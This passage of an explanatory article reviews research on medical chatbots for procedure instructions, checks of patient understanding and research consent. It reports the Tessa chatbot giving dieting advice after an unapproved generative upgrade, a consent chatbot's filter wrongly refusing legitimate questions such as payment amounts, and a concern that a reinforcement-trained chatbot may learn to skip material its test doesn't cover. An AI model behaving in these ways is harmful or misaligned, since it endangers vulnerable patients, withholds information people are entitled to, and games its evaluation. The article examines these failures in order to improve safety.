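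The test doesn't measure how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that several models had answered wrongly, and all 17 models date from 2025 or earlier. The trend within the test is more useful. For four kinds of problem that depend on long memory, average accuracy fell as conversations grew from 10 to 35 turns. The longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, but the result fits the explanation above.

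An AI guide can avoid much of this by splitting the work into short conversations, as ANTIDOTE did. Each conversation starts with a fresh prompt that contains only the instructions for that part, so a mistake in one can't spread to the next. But the chatbot also loses information it needs. If a patient says she takes insulin during the conversation about diet, the conversation about medicines will start without that fact. The program therefore has to store such facts and pass them on, or alert staff.

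### What flexible wording gains

Patients may prefer a chatbot that responds to what they say, and use it more. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), a pilot study, gives only partial support for this. For 30 days, 45 students received the same mindfulness lessons in one of three forms, and 42 finished. The lessons came from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. One group had web pages and videos. Another also had a general-purpose chatbot. The last group's chatbot had a prompt based on the therapy, searched a collection of documents about it, and led students through practice scenarios with feedback.

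The students were supposed to practise four times a week. They did so in 53.3% of weeks with the web pages, 42.3% with the general chatbot and 71.4% with the structured one. The groups did not differ in their scores on questionnaires about mindfulness and managing emotions.

With 13 to 15 students in each group, the differences in practice could be due to chance. If they are real, they suggest that structure matters more than free conversation, since students with the general chatbot practised least. But the structured version also had achievement rewards, which two students said in interviews had motivated them. One of the two also said the chatbot at times felt "a bit mechanical, always pushing the steps forward". Because both chatbots were generative, the study can't show whether a scripted chatbot with the same exercises would have done as well.

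*Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for people recovering from drug or alcohol problems that switched from rules to a language model. In the first version, patients chose from menus or typed phrases that the program recognised. The second lets them write freely, set their own kinds of goals and rehearse what they want to say at an appointment. Seven of the eight patients who tested the menus made at least one error, usually by pressing the wrong button, so free text could be an improvement.

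The new version needed protections that the old one didn't. Experts who tried it found that it sometimes assumed too quickly what the user wanted. More seriously, it didn't send risky messages to the safety pathway as reliably as they wanted, and rewriting its instructions didn't fix this. The developers then had four experts judge which of 200 messages called for a safety response, and used the judgements to train a separate model that now screens every message first. They went back to fixed text for the most dangerous moments, so the safety pathway includes scripted information on how to reach a person.

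The eight patients who tested the menu version of Suzy gave it an average usability score of 93 out of 100, far above the usual benchmark of 68. When the article appeared, only experts had reviewed the generative version, and a pilot with patients was under way. A clinic that chose the generative version because of that score would be relying on a test of the menu version.

### How Tessa came to give dieting advice

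Something like this happened with the chatbot Tessa. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a trial in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder got either the scripted chatbot or a place on a waiting list. After six months, the chatbot group's worries about weight and shape had fallen slightly more (d=0.19), and their odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had funded Tessa's development, offered it to the public, and a company called Cass operated it free of charge.

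In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), how it supported people with eating disorders. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. She published an account of her experience and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

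In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the people responsible agree that Cass made the change. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered it. But NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said that her team had tested only prewritten replies.

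She doesn't seem to have known about the upgrade either. The day after the withdrawal, Fortune (2023) reported that she had described Tessa as a program with a limited number of responses. According to the Houston Herald, she also said she didn't know how the weight-loss advice had got into the chatbot.

The generative feature probably produced the advice Maxwell received, but some of Tessa's other bad advice may have come from elsewhere. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders organisation complained that Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said that this text was scripted. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it, and it is unclear from public accounts who did. Cass removed the text, but apparently nobody then compared the whole chatbot with the version from the trial. Such a comparison might have revealed the new feature seven months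 before Maxwell found it.

### Evidence belongs to the version tested

The trial of Tessa was sound evidence about one set of prewritten messages and the rules that selected them, but it was no longer evidence that the chatbot was safe once Cass added generated answers. A version of a generative chatbot includes the model, the prompt, the documents it can search, and any program that controls the steps or checks the answers. Changing any of these can alter what patients read, even if the chatbot's name and screen stay the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that another model may respond differently to their prompt.

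Small changes can also cause faults. When Chan and colleagues added a reminder for users who hadn't entered an identification number, some users could no longer stop Tessa's messages. The reminder had nothing to do with unsubscribing, so a test of the reminder alone would probably have missed the fault. The researchers recommend recording every change and reviewing the logs regularly, even after a chatbot is supposedly finished.

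A hospital can't repeat a trial with 700 people each time a supplier updates a model, but it can keep a set of test conversations, including every failure found so far, and run all of them before a changed version reaches patients. With a generative chatbot, each conversation needs several runs because the answers vary. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance and let the hospital refuse them. The logs should record which version produced each message.

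This is also an argument for the mixed design. If a program displays the approved instructions and the model only answers questions, changing the model doesn't change the instructions, and the hospital can concentrate on retesting the answers.

### A worked example: preparing for a colonoscopy

The table below illustrates this division for colonoscopy preparation. A hospital would have to fill in the details from its own approved instructions. Text is fixed where a wrong word could injure the patient or spoil the procedure. The model answers questions too varied to script, as long as the approved text contains the answer. Anything that depends on the patient's medical history goes to staff. A program outside the model keeps the steps in order and calculates the times.

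| Step | Fixed text | Generated by the model | Goes to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Date, place and arrival time, taken from the booking system | Nothing | Any detail that the patient says is wrong |
| Food | The foods to avoid and the date to start | Answers about particular foods, based on the approved list | Foods that the list doesn't settle; diets for a medical condition |
| Medicines | The instruction that staff have chosen for each medicine | Nothing | Every question about stopping, missing or changing a medicine |
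| Laxative | The amount and clock time of each half | Answers about mixing and drinking it, if the approved text covers them | Vomiting, or not being able to finish |
| Check of understanding | The questions, the key points and the correct instruction after a mistake | Feedback on what the patient's restatement missed | A patient who still has it wrong after the set number of attempts |
| Journey home | The need for someone to take the patient home | A simpler explanation, if the patient asks for one | A patient who has nobody |
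| Warning signs | What to look for, and the emergency number | Nothing | An immediate alert if the patient reports one |
| Recap | The approved instructions again, with the patient's own dates and times | Nothing | Any question still open |

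## Checking that the person has understood

The colonoscopy plan relies heavily on a language model to judge whether the person has understood. Staff can reduce this reliance by deciding in advance what a good answer must contain and what happens when an answer is inadequate.

### Building the check

The first step is to divide the approved text into segments short enough for a person to repeat. Long segments test memory and give the model more chances to make errors. If the model mistakes a correct point for a missing one 3% of the time, it will reject about 9% of correct restatements of a segment with three key points, and about 26% for a segment with ten.

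Each key point should be something the person must know to do the step properly, and specific enough for a yes-or-no answer. "Understands fasting" is too vague. For example, a patient due at 9 am might be told (the times are illustrative): "Eat nothing after midnight. You may drink water until 7 am. After 7 am, drink nothing." The key points are no food after midnight and no drink after 7 am. A patient who doesn't realise that water is allowed earlier will be thirsty but can still have the procedure, so the chatbot can repeat that part without testing it.

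The chatbot shows the instruction and asks, "To check that I explained this clearly, could you tell me in your own words what you will eat and drink before your appointment?" The patient writes, "No food from midnight, then just water till I get there."

The model marks each key point as present, missing or wrong. The point about food is present, but the point about drink is wrong because the patient plans to drink until she arrives. If she had written only "no food from midnight", the point about drink would have been missing. Someone who leaves a point out may well know it and only need to be asked about it, but someone who gets it wrong needs the explanation again.

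The chatbot could correct the patient by writing, "You're right about food. Water is fine when you get up, but only until 7 am. After that, please drink nothing, not even water. If you're thirsty on the way here at 8, what will you do?" The program supplies the rule in its approved wording, so the model can't change the time. The question covers only the point that the patient got wrong, and she can't answer it by pasting the rule back. She writes that she will wait until afterwards, and the chatbot continues.

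If she had answered that a few sips would be all right, she would have missed the same point twice. With a limit of two attempts, the program would call a nurse and pass on the instruction, both answers and the point she missed. Outside working hours, it should show the approved instruction and a phone number, and leave the step marked as unfinished until someone has spoken to her.

A restatement can include every key point but add something dangerous, such as "and I'll take my insulin as usual". The model therefore has to check for additions, and the program should send any about medicines to staff. Models don't always agree about additions. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), three Gemini models checked 3,000 retellings of patient cases for clinically relevant additions. The main model agreed with one of the others 86.8% of the time, and with the third 78.9% of the time, on whether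 a retelling contained any.

### False passes and false rejections

The following example uses invented numbers to show how false passes (misunderstandings the checker accepts) relate to false rejections (adequate restatements it rejects).

Of 100 first restatements, 30 lack a key point. The checker catches 80% of these, so 24 people get corrective feedback and 6 go on with the misunderstanding. It also wrongly rejects 15% of the other 70, or 10.5 on average. About 9% of the 65.5 restatements it accepts therefore lack a key point, and about 30% of the 34.5 it rejects should have been accepted.

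Designers can make the checker stricter, for instance by telling the model to accept only points the person states outright, or looser, by letting it also accept points the person merely implies. The table compares two such checkers with the original, again with invented numbers.

| Checker | False passes | Share of all passes | False rejections | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 60%, wrongly refuses 5% | 12 | 15% | 3.5 | 16% |
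| Original: catches 80%, wrongly refuses 15% | 6 | 9% | 10.5 | 30% |
| Stricter: catches 95%, wrongly refuses 35% | 1.5 | 3% | 24.5 | 46% |

A single accuracy figure would be misleading here. The looser checker gives the right verdict on 84.5 of the 100 restatements, the original on 83.5 and the stricter one on 74. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would therefore buy the looser checker, which lets the most misunderstandings through.

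The results also depend on how well people understood the explanation. If a clearer explanation cuts inadequate restatements from 30 to 10, the original checker accepts only 2 of them. But 13.5 of its 21.5 refusals, about 63%, are now needless. Patients may find the check more annoying even though the chatbot is explaining things better.

Allowing retries increases false passes. A person who never grasps the point has a 20% chance of getting past the original checker on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance is 36% over two attempts and 49% over three. They won't be fully independent, because a model that has rejected one wording will probably reject a similar one. On the other hand, the feedback usually contains the right answer, which people can copy. A limit of two or three attempts therefore reduces false passes as well as sparing patients frustration.

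The checker can follow up on an unclear answer instead of accepting or refusing it. If the model can't determine whether the patient knows when to stop drinking, the program can show the question "May you drink water at 8 am?" with yes and no buttons. This takes a few seconds and should reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals.

### How well models judge free-text answers

Nobody seems to have published both how often a chatbot wrongly accepts real patients' restatements of medical instructions and how often it wrongly rejects them. In the closest recent test, *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), language models explained discharge instructions to another model that played the patient. After each conversation, the simulated patient answered six open questions, such as which symptoms should prompt a return to hospital. A further model, Gemma 4, compared each answer with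 the discharge note and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect.

Three physicians marked 119 of the same answers. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.82 among the physicians but only 0.62 between the model and the physicians, so the model was clearly a worse marker than another physician would have been. Kappa treats false passes and false rejections alike, so a hospital can't use it to predict which error the model would make more often.

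A larger model might do better, although the researchers found little sign of this in a related task. When GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-flash rated the quality of the conversations, they agreed with physicians about as well as Gemma 4 did. But this may be a poor test of the models, because it compared how each rater ranked the conversations, and the physicians mostly gave similar ratings but disagreed on which conversations were better.

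*Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* (Kleiman, 2026) used real people's words in a task much like marking key points. Twenty-five people, 12 of them with probable Alzheimer's disease, described a drawing of a kitchen in which a boy on a stool steals cookies while a sink overflows. Five models from 2024 marked 22 details as present or absent in each description. When their prompt included worked examples, the models made an average of 1.25 errors per description, compared with 1.20 for three human raters. Those same raters took part in the discussion that determined the correct marks, which probably made their error count slightly lower.

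About 6% of the marks were wrong. At that rate, roughly one in nine restatements with two key points would get at least one wrong mark, as would one in four with five key points. In practice, the errors cluster on a few details. One person said that water was spilling on the floor, and every model, in at least one run, marked this as saying that the sink was overflowing. One of the three human raters did the same. An AI guide that made this kind of error would credit a patient with understanding she hadn't shown. For example, a patient who writes "I'll skip breakfast" has implied that she won't eat in the morning, but she may still be planning a snack at 2 am.

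The study has some practical lessons for anyone writing the checker's prompt:

- Worked examples of borderline answers helped. Without them, the models made 1.58 errors per description.
- Asking about one detail at a time did not help. It led to 1.72 errors, even with examples, though newer models may handle this better.
- The models had to explain each mark briefly before giving it. Without this step, some of them couldn't even produce their marks in the required format.

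Kleiman also reports that the models were far more consistent than the human raters. But this compares three runs of one model with three different people, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Running the checker twice and comparing the verdicts will therefore miss many errors. Using a different model for the second check is probably a better safeguard.

Retelling a story from memory is closer to a restatement than describing a picture is. Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o score the retellings of 28 older adults, half of whom had mild cognitive impairment. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at about 0.65. In *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025), a simpler method that compares the meaning of a retelling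 with the events of the story reached 0.62 on a measure of consistency with human scores. Both figures are too low for a checker that has to judge patients individually.

Broader judgements may be harder still. In *Enhancing Automated Health Literacy Feedback*, Chen, Tran and colleagues had two small models judge whether nurses had used teach-back, plain language and open-ended questions. On nine scripts, the better model matched the experts' ratings 63% of the time. The models' small size may explain much of the disagreement, but the result is still a reason to prefer narrow key points.

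A hospital could measure its checker's accuracy by having two members of staff mark 200 restatements from a pilot without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample needs to include restatements the checker accepted, because complaints will reveal some wrong rejections but hardly any wrong acceptances. If 30% of the restatements lack a key point, the sample contains 60 inadequate ones. If the checker catches 48 of those, or 80%, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. Staff will want a larger sample for any key point that could lead to injury if missed.

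### When a correct restatement isn't enough

The calculation above counts only visibly incomplete restatements. A person can also write a complete restatement without understanding it, and a checker that reads only the text will accept it.

The simplest way to pass the check without understanding the instruction is to copy it, as happened in the ANTIDOTE trial. Hiding the instruction while the person types would prevent this, but would also turn the check into a memory test, which makes little sense if the patient will have the instructions at home. A better option is to have the program detect when a restatement closely matches the original and then ask about a concrete situation.

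A patient who can repeat an instruction a minute after reading it may still forget it by evening. According to studies cited in *DischargeSim* (2025), 40% to 80% of patients soon forget important discharge instructions or get them wrong. An AI guide can check the patient's understanding again the day before the procedure, and all patients should have the approved text in writing, regardless of how they answered.

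Someone who can restate an instruction correctly may still be unable to carry it out, so for practical skills staff use "show-back", in which the person demonstrates the task. A chatbot can't watch someone use an inhaler unless it has video, but it can check tasks done on a screen. For example, a study participant can make a practice diary entry, and the chatbot can check whether it is correct.

| Way of checking | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Where it fits |
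|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Misunderstandings that nobody foresaw | People can copy; the model can misjudge; it requires writing | Most instructions |
| Multiple-choice question | Whether the person recognises the right answer | People can guess; it covers only the mistakes on the list | Times and doses; people who find writing hard |
| "What would you do if" question | Whether the person can apply the rule | Staff must write each situation and agree on the answer; the model can misjudge | Mistakes that patients often make |
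| Demonstration | Whether the person can do it | It usually takes a member of staff | Inhalers, syringes, study diaries |

An ordinary program can mark multiple-choice questions without error, which is a large advantage. Someone who knows nothing has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer from four options, and about a 6% chance of doing so twice in a row. But a multiple-choice question would catch the mistake of the patient who planned to drink the second half of her laxative at the hospital only if someone had included that plan as an option. An AI guide can combine the methods by first asking the patient to restate the instructions, then asking a fixed question about any point where a misunderstanding could injure them.

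### Does checking improve what people do?

Most of the evidence on teach-back comes from studies of its use by human staff, and it is strongest for giving medicine to children. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. It found moderate-certainty evidence that parents and other caregivers measured doses more accurately and safely with teach-back, and low-certainty evidence that they knew more about the medicines. The evidence was of very low certainty for caregivers' confidence in their own ability and for their care of a child's diabetes or teeth.

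The trials tested teach-back together with other measures. In one, parents in an emergency department also got plain language, simplified leaflets and a standard dosing syringe. A well-marked syringe can prevent dosing errors without any conversation, so the trial can't show how much teach-back contributed. Şenol and colleagues also judged that none of the main results was at low risk of bias.

*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* reviews a programme during which the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 27.0% to 10.2%. The programme involved several professions and much more than teach-back, so the fall can't be attributed to teach-back alone. In another study in the review, patients who answered teach-back questions correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days (p=0.775). This suggests that a hospital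 shouldn't treat correct answers as evidence that a patient will be fine at home. It doesn't show that teach-back is useless, because readmission depends on many things besides understanding, above all how ill the patient is.

There is much less evidence for chatbots. The most relevant experiment is probably in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama model to explain a discharge note in conversation and ask the patient questions about it. They first had this model, called NoteAid-Chatbot, imitate artificial conversations about 8,000 invented discharge notes. They then used 2,000 more notes for reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. The chatbot taught a patient simulated by GPT-4o-mini, which then took a comprehension test, and the test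 score determined the reward.

The idea is attractive because it rewards the chatbot for what the patient learns, and developers can run thousands of such lessons cheaply. The chatbot's messages became shorter during training, and their reading level fell from nearly eleventh grade to about seventh grade, mostly in the first stage. However, the chatbot may learn methods that work only on simulated patients, which don't get tired, embarrassed or frightened. It may also learn to skip anything the test doesn't cover.

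The researchers then tried it on thirteen students, who played patients and spent 15 minutes in a text chat about a real discharge note they couldn't see. The students didn't know whether a person or the chatbot was teaching them. Afterwards they took a multiple-choice test.

| Who explained the note | Students taught | Average health literacy score | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|
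| A student without medical expertise | 5 | 33.20 | 0.650 |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 34.25 | 0.719 |
| An expert | 4 | 35.75 | 0.750 |

Jang and colleagues' experiment is far too small to support their claim that the chatbot surpassed the non-experts. They couldn't run a significance test. Each note had between five and ten questions, so the gap between the chatbot and the non-experts is less than one question per student. The groups' health literacy scores also rise in the same order as their comprehension scores, which could account for some of the difference. The students often asked several things in one message, and the chatbot couldn't deal with them one at a time as the human teachers did.

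Even a large version of this experiment would not show whether checking helps, because it compares whole teachers rather than testing checking separately. The ANTIDOTE trial can't show it either, since both of its groups had the same AI guide. No trial seems to have isolated the effect of a chatbot's corrective feedback. To do so, researchers could give everyone the same chatbot and have it ask them to restate the instructions, but randomise whether it corrects mistakes or simply thanks the person and goes on. They would then need to measure what people did, for example how many arrived properly fasted.

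Until someone runs such a trial, the case for corrective feedback rests mostly on common sense and the results with human staff. The case is reasonable, since a patient who writes that she will drink water until she arrives is better off being told not to. But only prompting a model to check understanding may achieve little. In DischargeBench, Jang and colleagues told every model to confirm comprehension after each important point, and simulated patients who talked with the best one, GPT-5.5, still scored an average of 0.72 out of 1. They could consult the whole conversation while answering, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap.

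### People who find it hard to write an answer

Asking people to restate an instruction tests their writing as well as their understanding. About 36% of American adults have limited health literacy, according to a survey that Jang and colleagues cite in their article on NoteAid, and many other patients would be writing in a second language. A strict checker may reject "no eat 12 night, no water 7" as unclear, even though the person who typed it has understood the fasting instruction. In research, where valid consent requires understanding, the same strictness could keep people out of a study they had understood.

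An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. In the invented example, the checker refused 15% of the 70 adequate restatements. Suppose that 60 of them came from fluent writers and 10 from people writing in a second language. If the checker refused 10% of the first group and 45% of the second, the overall rate would still be 15%. Staff who test a checker should therefore calculate its error rates separately for each group, and collect enough restatements from the smaller groups to do so.

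Published tests are little help here because DischargeBench assumes fluent English and leaves out patients with psychiatric or cognitive conditions, and NoteAid was tested by university students. Distrust may also make understanding harder to check. In DischargeBench, GPT-5.5's comprehension score was 0.80 with neutral simulated patients but 0.53 with distrustful ones. Across the models, low scores with distrustful patients came mostly from failures to restate the diagnosis. A real person who doubts a diagnosis may likewise decline to repeat it, and a checker could easily mistake this for confusion.

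Many people find speaking easier than typing, but speech recognition can introduce errors. Kleiman found that the software sometimes repeated phrases or transcribed background noise as speech, and corrected the transcripts by hand before any model scored them. Nobody does this for an AI guide, so it should show or read back the answer it has recorded before judging it. The patient can then quickly correct a mistake such as "seven" for "eleven", which sound alike. Buttons and pictures avoid these errors but allow some guessing. People who are more comfortable in another language should be able to answer in it, once staff have tested the checker in that language.

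Cognitive impairment is harder to accommodate. People with early Alzheimer's disease tend to leave out details even when describing a picture in front of them. If such a person omits a key point, a checker can't tell whether they have misunderstood it, forgotten it or failed to find the words. Asking repeatedly would only distress them, so the program should bring in a member of staff after the first failed attempt. Staff can arrange for a relative or carer to go through the instructions too. If the carer will prepare the meals and the laxative, the carer's restatement is the one to check.

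## Explaining a study to people deciding whether to join

Research teams can use a chatbot to explain a study to people who haven't decided whether to take part. Patients using an AI guide to prepare for a colonoscopy have already agreed to the procedure, but people considering a study must still give informed consent before they join. Researchers must tell them the relevant facts, and they must understand those facts, have the mental capacity to decide, and be free to refuse.

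US rules list what people must be told before they join a study, including its purpose and length, the procedures, the risks and benefits, the alternatives to joining, and the right to leave at any time without penalty. Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) reproduce much of this list in *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*.

An error in explaining a study does a different kind of harm from an error in instructions for a procedure. If a chatbot gives the wrong fasting time, the hospital may have to rebook the patient, and somebody will notice. If it tells a patient that joining a trial is the only way to get treatment, she may agree to something she would have refused, and nothing visibly goes wrong. The researchers have wronged her even if the trial does her no physical harm. A mistake can also put people off a study they would have wanted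 to join.

Many people misunderstand studies even when no chatbot is involved. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of research from 1961 to 2006 in which 50% of patients and participants understood randomisation, 47% understood that taking part was voluntary, and 44% understood that they could withdraw.

### A chatbot that goes through the form

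*Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early study and the main experiment on research consent. It recruited 238 American adults online for a survey about problematic social media use. Half, chosen at random, read an ordinary consent form. The other half went through the same text with a chatbot called Rumi, which showed it one section at a time and took questions.

Rumi drew its answers from a prepared collection instead of composing them. The researchers wrote more than 200 questions with answers, had the language model GPT-3 produce alternative wordings, and checked all of these by hand. During the conversation, software matched each question the person asked to one in the collection.

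People who used Rumi got 61% of the comprehension questions right, compared with 46% of those who read the form. They also recalled somewhat more of the two colours the researchers had planted in the text (0.76 against 0.51 on average). They asked Rumi 449 questions, and it answered 389.

They also spent longer on it, an average of 7.75 minutes compared with 1.24, and this might explain the whole difference. The experiment didn't include a form that appeared one section at a time, which might have slowed people down too. The stakes were also low, since participants were agreeing only to a survey.

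Rumi's users trusted the researchers more to handle their data properly (5.60 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale). Xiao and colleagues count this as a benefit, which it is if people trusted the researchers because they understood the safeguards. But if Rumi's friendly manner raised their trust, it could also make people more willing to join a risky study.

### Trials since then

Newer trials mostly concern consent to treatment, usually an operation. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, only a few of them randomised trials in which patients used an AI tool. In one of these, patients understood the risks of a procedure better with AI assistance than when a physician explained them. In another, on counselling before a vasectomy, consultations took 7.7 minutes with the tool and 10.6 without it. Clinicians also rated understanding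 higher among patients who used the tool (8.8 against 6.7), but these ratings are the clinicians' impressions, not test results. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all the randomised trials they assessed.

In a third trial, patients awaiting a knee replacement were less anxious after a consent process that included ChatGPT. Lower anxiety is welcome before an operation, but patients might also be calmer if they had heard less about the risks. *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (2025) reports results only for patients who had the surgery and completed every questionnaire. It would therefore leave out anyone who decided against the operation after learning more about it, which is a weakness in a study of consent.

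*RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) describes a generative chatbot of the same name, built at Stanford University for research consent. The chatbot draws on 36 prepared questions and answers, and a filter blocks questions that seem out of scope. The researchers wanted to know whether it would refuse questions it shouldn't answer, including some it could answer accurately. For example, even a sensible reply to "Would you join if you were me?" may sway a decision that belongs to the person asking.

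The researchers asked the chatbot 100 questions it should refuse and 36 it should answer. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published.

| System | Wrongly answered (of 100) | Wrongly refused (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | 3 | 11 |
| The same system without the filter | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 with the consent form in its prompt | 10 | 0 |

The filter prevented three bad answers and blocked six good ones. RESPECT also avoided giving exact payment figures when asked, although people reasonably want to know the payment before they join. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that riskier studies should accept more refusals to answer. This makes sense only if people can quickly reach a member of staff after each refusal, because those considering a risky study need answers most.

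GPT-4's answers also matched the reference answers more closely than RESPECT's did, so retrieval may be the wrong choice when a document is short enough to fit in the prompt. Research staff rated most of RESPECT's answers above 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but no prospective participants used RESPECT. As of December 2026, no randomised trial seems to have tested a generative chatbot with people deciding whether to join a real study.

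### Consent forms written by models

Using a model to draft the consent form is safer, because staff can correct the draft before prospective participants read it. US rules now require the form to begin with a short section of key information, meant to help people see why they might or might not want to join. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi and colleagues (2025) had Mistral 8x22B write this section for four studies at a Massachusetts medical school. Eight raters compared its versions with versions written by people.

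The model and the human writers were about equally accurate and complete, and neither did especially well on risks. Judging from the scores, raters found the model's account of the risks incomplete in three of eight ratings and the human account incomplete in five of eight. On a checklist of clear writing, the model scored 90.63% for understandability and the human writers 67.19%. The model scored 100% for "actionability" and the human writers 0%, but this score depends on a single item, whether the text explains how the reader gives consent.

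The checklist comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had used the same checklist to write the model's prompts, and the human writers probably weren't working from it. The raters also co-wrote the article, and nobody asked prospective participants to read either version.

Carey reports in *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value* that a Turkish study did test readers. Ural Koç and colleagues in Ankara gave 122 adults either a standard consent form or one written by ChatGPT, for a radiology procedure to treat either liver tumours or parasitic cysts. The researchers had checked ChatGPT's versions and found nothing invented or left out. Readers of those versions scored 82.9% on a comprehension test, compared with 77.3% for readers of the standard forms (p=0.04).

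The evidence is weaker than the p-value alone suggests. Within each procedure the gap was about five points, but with so few readers it could easily be due to chance (p=0.13 for both). ChatGPT's form for the tumour procedure had 481 words and the standard form had 1,570, so any short form might have done as well. About three quarters of participants still felt they needed to ask a doctor questions.

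Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) found in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* that shorter forms have a drawback of their own. They asked 334 American adults to imagine they were considering a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. Each person read one of three forms and then took a test without being able to look back at it.

| Form | Pages | Words | US school grade needed | Average score |
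|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, from the actual drug trial | 21 | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% |
| Medium | 14 | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% |
| Short | 3 | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% |

The researchers and a firm that specialises in health literacy produced the medium form by cutting repetition, simplifying the language, and putting risks into tables. They used no AI, and the form beat the original by almost 14 points. A test of whether a model writes good consent forms should therefore compare its work with a carefully edited form, not one already known to be bad. The short form was as easy to read as the medium one but did no better than the original, so simply telling a model to make a form as brief as possible may not help.

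At least 93% of the people in each group felt well informed, even in the group that read the long form and got a third of the answers wrong. Self-reports are therefore a poor guide to whether a consent aid works. In the study by Gao and colleagues, 11 of 13 cancer patients felt that a summary written by GPT-4 and edited by an oncologist had improved their understanding of a study they had just discussed with staff. The researchers did not test whether the patients understood it better.

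Better forms may also matter less in a real trial. Medical Xpress' *Concise consent forms are effectively understood* (2017) describes a comparison of concise and standard forms within START, an HIV treatment trial. Among 4,229 people, the concise form made no difference to comprehension, possibly because staff had already talked patients through the important points.

### What conversation and testing add

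Older reviews also suggest that talking helps people understand a study. In a 2004 review in *JAMA*, Flory and Emanuel concluded that more one-to-one conversation with a member of the study team or a neutral educator was the most effective aid. Nishimura and colleagues pooled later trials with the earlier ones and found that extended discussion raised understanding by about half a standard deviation. In the largest of those trials, cancer patients who had an extra phone call with a nurse scored 83%, compared with 66% for those who didn't.

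Nishimura and colleagues found an even larger effect for improved forms, 1.73 standard deviations. That figure is hard to believe, since only 41% of the individual interventions of that type produced a significant gain. Video and other multimedia had no clear effect. A newer trial, *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026), also found that adding video to an electronic form changed neither understanding nor the share of people who agreed to join.

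Researchers have also tried testing people on the study and correcting their mistakes, but Nishimura and colleagues found only three such interventions. In one, 100 older volunteers took a quiz and repeated it up to three times if they got anything wrong. They scored 89%, against 69% for the comparison group. If the final test reused the quiz questions, some volunteers may have learned the answers without understanding the study much better. The other two interventions raised scores by 10 or 11 points among patients with mental illness, but the samples of 24 and 32 people were too small to rule out chance.

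In *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent for Medical and Surgical Procedures*, Glaser, Nouri and colleagues (2020) reviewed newer studies of consent to treatment and viewed testing more favourably. Interactive aids appeared to work best, particularly those with teach-back or a test followed by feedback, but 23 of the 52 studies had a high risk of bias.

Chatbots can both converse with people and test them, but the discussion trials don't show that a chatbot would also help. In those trials, people talked to a nurse, a doctor or another member of staff, who could see or hear how they reacted. Bickmore and colleagues, who built the virtual discharge nurse, had a similar animated character explain a consent form. Volunteers who heard the explanation scored 42% and the others 39%, but with only 18 people, the experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit.

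### Which uses have evidence behind them

*Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a review in *NEJM AI*, sorts the uses of these models into seven types: writing glossaries, rewriting in plain language, making visual aids, formatting documents for accessibility, translating, checking comprehension, and helping with consent through a chatbot. The main failures it describes are invented information, omissions and demographic bias.

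Koç and colleagues directly measured how well readers understood plain-language rewrites, but only for texts about treatment, not studies. The evidence on comprehension checks is mostly about the quality of the questions. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,335 multiple-choice questions from the consent forms of 91 cancer trials. For 98% of the questions, most readers chose the answer GPT-4 had marked as correct. The researchers then examined 78 of the most disputed questions and found 17 faulty, usually because more than one answer was right.

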